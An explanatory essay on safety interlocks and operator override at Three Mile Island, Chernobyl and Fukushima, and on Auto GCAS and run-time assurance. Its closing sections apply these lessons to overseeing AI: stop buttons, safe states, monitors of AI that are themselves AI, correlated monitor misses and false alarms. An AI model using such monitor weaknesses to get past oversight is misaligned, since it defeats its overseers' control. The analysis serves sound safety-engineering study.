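### What a ban on stopping would cost

A hard rule against cutting the injection would almost certainly have prevented the damage at Three Mile Island. But it would cause problems during other faults and when injection starts unnecessarily. The NRC's *Issue 8* describes a review of records from 1969 to 1980 that found a high rate of unneeded injections. In a system without a leak, continued injection can raise the pressure until relief valves open, and one might stick open.

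Suppose that 1 in 100 automatic injections is a response to a real leak, that operators wrongly stop 1 in 10 of those, and that each such mistake costs $1.5 billion. Letting operators stop the pumps then costs an average of $1.5 million per injection. Leaving the pumps on for 20 unnecessary minutes would probably cost much less, so with these invented figures, a temporary ban on stopping them looks worthwhile.

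A permanent ban on stopping injection would be dangerous when a tube breaks inside a steam generator. Reactor water then leaks into the steam system for as long as the reactor's pressure is higher, and injection keeps that pressure up. The NRC says the steam generator can fill until its safety valve lifts, and the valve may not close properly afterwards. This would let radioactive water and steam out of the plant.

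On 25 January 1982, a steam generator tube broke at the Ginna plant in New York State, and injection started automatically at 9:28 a.m., according to the NRC's sequence of events. A safety valve on the damaged steam generator opened and closed three times, and water escaped through it. At 10:38 the operators stopped the injection to prevent further escape through the valve, the NRC reports. A rule against ever stopping injection would have forced them to keep feeding the leak.

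Operators therefore need some power to stop injection, and the 1979 conditions were a reasonable way to limit that power. They made the decision depend on both pressure and temperature, which are hard to misread in the same way. An interlock could enforce the same conditions, but then a faulty thermometer could stop operators from dealing with a broken tube.

### Chernobyl: a reactor its shutdown system could not stop

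On 26 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. At 1:23:40 a.m., an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within about ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart.

Soviet officials first blamed the crew almost entirely, and an international advisory group to the IAEA largely accepted their account in 1986. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, the group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. The volume includes a report by a Soviet commission that compared the reactor with Soviet safety rules and found that it broke many of them.

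The reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, but steam absorbed fewer, so boiling tended to increase the power, which caused more boiling. At high power, an opposing effect in the hot fuel kept this in check. Below about 20% power, the effect of boiling was stronger, and the reactor was prone to sudden surges, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* explains. The crew ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat, about 6% of full power. They had planned on 700 or more, but the power had dropped almost to zero at 12:28 a.m., for reasons nobody has established, and they could not raise it back to that level.

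While the reactor ran at reduced power, xenon built up in the fuel. Xenon absorbs neutrons, so the crew had to pull more and more control rods out to keep the reaction going. The operating rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. Calculations after the accident put the actual number at eight.

### Which protections mattered

The 1986 account emphasised protections that the crew had switched off. Most of them turned out to have little to do with the explosion.

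| Protection | What the crew did | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Disconnected it about 11 hours before the test, with the chief engineer's approval | No; it would not have prevented or reduced the accident |
| Trip when both turbines stop | Blocked it, as the procedures required at low power | Probably not; the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Trip on low water level in the steam drums | Left it at the lower of two settings, against the rules | No; the lower setting still worked |
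| Turbine shutdown on low steam pressure | Lowered the setting, as the rules allowed | No; it protected the turbine |
| Trips on high power and fast power rise | Left them on | They acted three seconds after the button, too late to help |

In 1986, the advisory group wrote that the automatic shutdown triggered when both turbines stop would have saved the reactor. By 1992, the group thought this shutdown might have caused the same explosion when the turbine stopped, 36 seconds before the operator pressed the button.

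No automatic system enforced the minimum of 15 rods in the core. The equipment for calculating the number was about 50 metres from the operators' controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The crew probably didn't know the number during the test. They thought the minimum was meant to keep the power evenly spread, because nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it.

The advisory group still faulted the crew. It called disconnecting the emergency cooling for so long a sign of a poor attitude to safety, and it thought changing the test on the spot was worse. But even if the crew had left every protection in the table switched on, they could not have shut the reactor down safely.

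### How the shutdown button added power

Each control rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, and below it a length of graphite. When the crew pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The shutdown then worked like this:

1. The rods started down, and their absorbing sections entered the top of the core, where the reaction began to slow.
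2. The graphite moved down as well, pushing out the water in the bottom of the core.
3. The reaction at the bottom sped up, because the graphite absorbed fewer neutrons than the water it replaced.
4. The extra heat boiled more water, which increased the power again.

The rods needed 18 seconds to enter the core fully. They moved at about 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the 1.25 metres of water. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, instruments showed that power was dangerously high and rising fast. Six seconds later they showed a ruptured fuel channel. The rods jammed about halfway down.

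With few rods in the core, many were fully withdrawn and had water beneath them, so the effect was large. The Soviet commission reports that with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, pressing the button would have strongly reduced the reaction. With 15, it would have had only a weak effect for the first six seconds. With seven, it would have sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

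Estimates of what followed are very sensitive to the starting conditions. In one set of calculations, a 20% variation in the initial power distribution determined whether the total power rose 31-fold or 64-fold in six and a half seconds. Nuclear Engineering International gives an estimated peak of 140 to 400 times full power.

What started the surge is also uncertain. The slowing pumps may have let the water begin to boil before the rods moved. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the power had not risen as the pumps slowed. He had been convicted over the accident and was not a neutral witness, but the Soviet commission also found nothing in the instrument data that called for a shutdown before the operator pressed the button, and it could not establish why he pressed it. The IAEA's advisory group thought the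 rods were probably decisive but left the question open.

### What another rule would have done at Chernobyl

The rule that operators may always start a trip but never stop one would not have helped, because nobody tried to stop this one. The rule also works only if a trip makes the reactor safer, and the commission thought that from about 12:30 that morning, any trip, automatic or manual, would have damaged the core.

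An automatic trip at 15 rods might have prevented the accident, because it would have acted while the rods could still slow the reaction. The crew's rules required a shutdown at that point, but the crew kept the reactor running when the computer indicated, on the morning before the accident, that they had reached it. The computer's calculation was unreliable, however, because it left out 12 rods.

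The designers had been reluctant to let the automation shut the reactor down quickly. Soviet rules normally required a protective action to run to completion. But because the electricity grid depended heavily on these plants, the design documents called for a controlled power reduction after most faults and for dropping all the rods only if the plant lost all its power. The commission concluded that the designers had put the electricity supply ahead of nuclear safety and had given operators some of the protection system's work.

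Engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983, during the start-up of another reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. He also proposed that operators leave no more than 150 rods fully withdrawn, but nobody adopted this limit. It would not have been enough, because a crew could have complied with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

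After the accident, Soviet engineers raised the minimum to 30 rods, kept the rods from withdrawing far enough to leave water beneath the graphite, and added a shutdown system that works in 2.5 seconds. The changes to the rods removed the main danger. Bypassing the emergency protection now also requires two keys, though crews disabling protection had little to do with this accident.

### Fukushima Unit 1: the condenser that closed itself off

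On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, and cut the plant off from the electricity grid. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, labelled A and B, to cool the reactor in this situation. Steam from the reactor rises into pipes that run through a tank of cold water, where it condenses and drains back to the reactor. The system works without pumps as long as its valves are open.

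Both condensers started automatically at 2:52 p.m. Over the next 11 minutes the reactor's pressure fell from about 7 megapascals to 4.5. The pressure of boiling water determines its temperature, so the water had cooled by about 28°C, a rate of roughly 150°C an hour. The plant's procedures limited cooling to 55°C an hour to protect the thick steel of the reactor vessel from stress, and the operators stopped both condensers at 3:03. They then controlled the cooling by opening and closing a valve on condenser A, which they last closed at about 3:34.

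The tsunami arrived a few minutes later and flooded the plant's electrical equipment. Each condenser had two valves inside the reactor's containment and two outside. If a condenser pipe broke outside the containment, radioactive steam could escape, so a detection system would signal all four valves to close. The designers had made this system fail-safe in the usual way, so it sent the same signal if it lost power. The flooding therefore shut off the condenser cooling when the plant had already lost nearly all its other cooling.

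How far the inner valves closed depended on which power supply failed first. The detection system ran on batteries, but the valve motors ran on alternating current. If the batteries failed first, the motors could respond to the signal to close until they lost power too.

### What remains in dispute at Unit 1

Investigators have disagreed about how much cooling the condenser could still provide. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser stopped working when the power failed. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the water level in tank A had fallen from 80% to 65% by October, which led TEPCO, the plant's owner, to think the valves had not closed fully. Tank B was still about 80% full.

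Some battery power returned that evening, and the operators found the two outer valves on condenser A closed. They opened them at 6:18 p.m. and steam appeared, but seven minutes later they closed one again, apparently fearing that the tank was running dry. They reopened it at about 9:30. The tank could have lost its water while both valves were open, so the missing water does not show that the condenser kept working after the tsunami.

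They had much more water than they had feared. If each tank held 100 tonnes when full, the two still contained 145 tonnes in October. Heating and boiling that much water takes about 377 gigajoules. Unit 1 had run at 1,380 megawatts of heat, so if decay heat averaged 1% of that, the unused water could have cooled the reactor for more than seven hours. Instead the core melted, and a hydrogen explosion wrecked the top of the building the next afternoon.

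The inquiries also disagreed about why the operators first stopped the condensers. TEPCO cited the limit on the cooling rate. The Japanese parliament's inquiry gave more weight to operators who said they had wanted to check for a leak, and it could not rule out that the earthquake had caused a small one. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority later reviewed the possible leak and the state of the condenser. The reason matters for judging the operators but makes less difference to what happened next, because the order to close the valves would have gone out even if both condensers had been running.

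### Choosing the safe direction

Closing the condenser's valves is safe if a pipe has broken and dangerous if the reactor needs cooling. A designer who has to choose one direction for a loss of power can compare the two risks. Let *p* be the chance that a pipe has broken when the detection system loses power, *B* the harm from leaving the valves open on a broken pipe, and *C* the harm from cutting off the condenser when no pipe has broken. The valves should close only if

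*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If one loss of power in 1,000 came with a broken pipe, *B* would have to be about 1,000 times as large as *C* to justify the designers' choice. That is possible when a single fuse has blown and the plant has several other ways to cool the reactor, because *C* is then close to zero. After the tsunami, *C* was the loss of almost the only cooling left, so a choice that made sense for a small electrical fault was badly wrong for a large one.

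If the valves had instead stayed where they were, condenser A would still have been off, because the operators had closed one valve just before the tsunami. But that valve was outside the containment and ran on batteries, so they could have restored the full flow by opening it when some power returned. If they had also left the condenser running, it would have kept cooling the reactor without any power.

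A strict rule against stopping protection would have saved the core at Three Mile Island and made no difference at Chernobyl. At Fukushima it could have done harm, because closing the valves was a protective action, and operators overrode it by reopening them that evening. The rule against negating a correct safety action would not have settled whether operators should be allowed to reopen the valves, since the detection system was still signalling them to close.

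Designers could make the closing signal depend on whether the reactor has other cooling. But the automation would need working sensors and power to detect this, and Unit 1 had lost both.

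## Automatic ground collision avoidance and the comparison with AI systems

Around 1997, Bernard Ziegler of Airbus asked why airlines that wanted pilots to obey every "pull up" warning did not automate the pull-up. The US Air Force has since automated it on its F-16 fighters with the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, but the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. Engineers now use a similar arrangement to supervise controllers trained on data, so Auto GCAS offers a more direct comparison with AI than the limits on an Airbus or a Boeing.

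Fighter pilots can lose their sense of which way is up or pass out in a hard turn, and an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a spoken warning. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

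### When Auto GCAS takes over

The system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a stored map of ground heights, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path meets the buffered ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
4. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

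The engineers had to decide how long Auto GCAS should wait before pulling up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers measured how much time each pilot had left before the last possible recovery, which would just scrape the ground. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up before so little time remained, so Auto GCAS should not be a nuisance if it acts then.

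Earlier systems had used height above the ground to decide when to act, which works badly because the height needed to recover depends so much on the dive. By the formula for pulling out of a dive at constant speed, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 450 knots loses about 1,270 feet in a 5 g pull-up. A delay of 1.5 seconds before the pull-up adds about 800 feet, so recovery must start at roughly 2,100 feet, or higher if the aircraft must roll level first. In a 5-degree dive at the same speed, about 115 feet is enough. A single trigger height low enough to avoid constant false alarms in shallow dives would therefore be too low to prevent a crash in a steep one.

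Pilots can anticipate an activation because two arrows on the head-up display move towards each other and meet when the system is about to act.

### Why avoiding collisions comes last

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision.

"Do no harm" means that Auto GCAS stays passive if a system it depends on has failed. It also stays passive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and at a very high angle of attack. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery or start one by hand. "Do not impede" means that the system does not act during landings, and that pilots can switch it off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

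The order makes sense because pilots decide whether to leave the system on. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Suppose one version could prevent 98% of crashes, but its false alarms led a quarter of pilots to disable it. It would then prevent about 74%. A version that waited longer to pull up and could prevent only 90% would save more lives if everyone left it on.

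The pilot's power to interrupt a recovery does little harm in the cases the system exists for, because an unconscious pilot cannot use it. A disoriented pilot can use it, and might fight a correct recovery as the captain of Kenya Airways 507 fought his autopilot. The designers accepted that risk, presumably because a recovery triggered by mistake near the ground or another aircraft could also kill. Reactor designers, who have a safe state to fall back on, let operators start a trip but not stop it.

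### Saves, gaps and trust

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's page gives lower figures, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, probably because it is older. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also counts 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s.

Lockheed Martin makes the aircraft and AFRL helped develop the system, so neither is neutral. But saves are much easier to establish for this system than for envelope protection, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive. Popular Science reports two such cases in 2020, with recoveries beginning about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped fly the aircraft out of the dive.

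The totals count neither needless recoveries nor crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate its error rates. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The remaining 2%, and any crashes that happen while the system is off or withholding a recovery, result from meeting the first two requirements.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. Avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots' trust in the system. They also valued its reliability in tests, the arrows on the display, and a recovery manoeuvre that resembled their own training. In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) found that those who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. Neither study can show whether trust makes pilots safer. Lyons and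 colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, as the crew at Habsheim may have done because their A320 would not stall.

Light aircraft could use the same idea, but they climb less well. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes 53 test flights with a version connected to an ordinary autopilot. The FAA sponsored the report but has not adopted it as policy. The system avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Because such autopilots normally pull less than 2 g, a civil system has to begin the recovery earlier or turn the aircraft away from high ground as it climbs. The report's design requires a way for the pilot to disconnect the system immediately.

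### From pilots to learned controllers

Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as one example of run-time assurance. In this approach, a complex controller, such as a person or a neural network, runs the system while a simple monitor watches it. A simple backup takes over when the system reaches a boundary. Engineers use the name Simplex architecture for the version that switches control entirely to the backup.

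The boundary has to lie well before the danger itself. A car travelling at speed *v* with maximum braking *a* can stop before a wall at distance *d* only if

*v*² / (2*a*) < *d*.

A vehicle travelling at 30 metres a second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, needs 56 metres to stop. If it is already 50 metres from a wall, no controller can prevent a collision. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still succeed, just as Auto GCAS acts before the last possible pull-up.

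This appeals to engineers because nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will always behave safely. They can instead verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, which stay the same however complicated the main controller becomes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the backup only has to keep the system safe, not do the main controller's job.

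The proof covers only the dangers the engineers modelled. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested run-time assurance on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their system blended the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

λ was close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot flew normally, and rose to 1 at the limit. In 14 tests, a pilot tried to break limits on height, position and load. The aircraft stayed within its height and position limits, but it exceeded the load limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complex way than the model did. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against a height limit, because the team had chosen to leave the pilot some control there.

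In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The system had no limit for that, so an aircraft could meet every limit its designers chose and still be in danger. The team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

### Tests with neural networks

In the X-62A tests, the system supervised a human pilot. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace with a learned component. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft was from the centreline, and the steering relied on that estimate. To provoke errors, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon.

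Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. When the predicted position became unsafe, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft, which kept it within bounds. This is good evidence that a monitor can limit the effects of a bad network's errors when the error can be measured as a distance and stopping is usually safe. The designers still tried to avoid unnecessary stops on the runway.

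Learned controllers have also flown the X-62A, with people as the backup. The research agency DARPA began these flights in late 2022. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software had first learned air combat in what its programme manager called "billions" of simulations. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that in later dogfights, the safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently but never had to. That is encouraging, but even 100 flights without an intervention would be compatible with a rate of about one needed intervention every 33 flights.

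Regulators want evidence about the learned part as well as the monitor. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising teams of AI agents, guidance from EASA (2024 and 2026) and the FAA (2024) puts learned components through a development process with independent verification. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for that process. Cofer described a more ambitious goal for an earlier industry standard, letting developers of uncrewed aircraft keep changing the complex software without recertifying the aircraft. That would be reasonable only if the monitor covered every danger a new version could introduce.

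### What the 2024 case study drew from Airbus and Boeing

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two manufacturers to draw lessons for AI. The study, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examines people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. It concludes that neither design philosophy is inherently better, and that each works if the company applies it consistently and explains any departure from it to users. It also concludes that keeping a person "in the loop" cannot prevent every accident.

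The advice about departures is the most useful part for AI, because developers update models often and users may not know what has changed. Boeing's MCAS is evidence for it, since pilots had little reason to expect such a system on a Boeing. MCAS is a poor example of over-reliance, though, because the Lion Air crew kept trying to counteract the software.

The study has weaker evidence that both philosophies work. It cites the popularity and good safety records of both makers' aircraft, but those records cannot isolate the effect of hard or soft limits.

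The study also compares two US air defence systems, and this comparison bears more directly on human approval of AI decisions. The Army preferred to run its Patriot missiles in automatic mode. In 2003, Patriot units misidentified two friendly aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had confirmed the system's mistaken identification. The Navy trained crews of its similar Aegis system to make the decisions themselves. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. A rule requiring human approval would not have been enough in either case, because people confirmed some of Patriot's errors and the *Vincennes* crew overlooked correct information from Aegis.

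### Which AI systems have a limit or a safe state

Airbus's limits restrain the human pilot, whereas most proposals for overseeing AI restrain the machine. Evidence that pilots make fewer fatal mistakes with a hard limit gives some support to putting a simple, well-tested check on whichever controller is harder to predict, but it does not show that an AI system should overrule people.

Such a check requires something to measure, and stopping the system requires a safe state to stop in. AI uses differ widely in whether they have these, as this rough assessment shows.

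| Use of AI | Measurable limit | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | Distance from the centreline | Usually stopped, but not on an active runway |
| Flying an aircraft | Height, speed and load | None; something else must fly it |
| Drafting text for a person to check | Length and format, but not truth | Yes, if nobody acts on the text unchecked |
| Making payments | Amount and recipient | Holding the next payment, though money already sent may be gone |
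| Changing a live database | Which records and how many, but not whether the changes are right | Between completed changes, or after staff restore a copy |

A common proposal is to let an authorised person stop an AI system at any time. Stopping a drafting tool is like tripping a reactor, because a needless stop wastes only some time. Abruptly stopping a system halfway through changing a database could leave the records inconsistent, so the designers need to provide a way to finish or reverse the current step. In an aircraft, a stop button is useful only if a backup can take over the flying. In every case, the person also has to notice the problem in time, which nobody could have done in the two seconds of Qantas 72's first pitch-down.

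Even a measurable limit may not cover what people care about. A payment can be small, go to an approved recipient and still be a mistake. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that run-time assurance has mainly dealt with physical dangers such as collisions, and tries to extend it to checking whether a high-level command leaves a vehicle able to complete its mission. The flight limits on Germanwings 9525 had a similar gap, since the aircraft stayed within all of them as it descended into a mountain.

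### Whether the monitor is independent

Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network they supervise. They can when the monitor only has to check the distance from a centreline. Judging whether a long piece of advice is sound may be as hard as writing it, so the obvious monitor is another AI model, which is not much easier to verify than the first.

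*GURU* offers a partial answer with a design in which AI agents make proposals, established tools such as collision-avoidance algorithms provide the verified alternative, and fixed rules determine which is used. This should work well for tasks that already have such a tool, but much of the appeal of general-purpose AI is that it can do tasks for which no such tool exists.

Two models can also share a weakness, for instance because they learned from similar data. Suppose that an AI system makes a harmful error in 1 of 1,000 tasks and that its monitor misses 1 error in 100. If the failures are independent, a harmful error gets through once in 100,000 tasks. If a fifth of the errors also fool the monitor for the same reason, the rate becomes

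0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0002,

or about 2 in 10,000, which is 20 times as high. A second copy of the same monitor would barely help, for the same reason that a fifth identical channel barely helps a reactor.

Using different kinds of monitor reduces the problem, but the monitors can still depend on each other. In Cofer's design, the image-processing monitor could correct the GPS position, and either could supply the inertial monitor's starting point. An error in the images could therefore spread to all three.

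A monitor also has to avoid too many false alarms. If the monitor in the example wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tasks, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real error it caught. Staff reviewing them might start approving them without looking or switch the monitor off. Concern about this kind of reaction led the designers of Auto GCAS to rank avoiding collisions last among their priorities.
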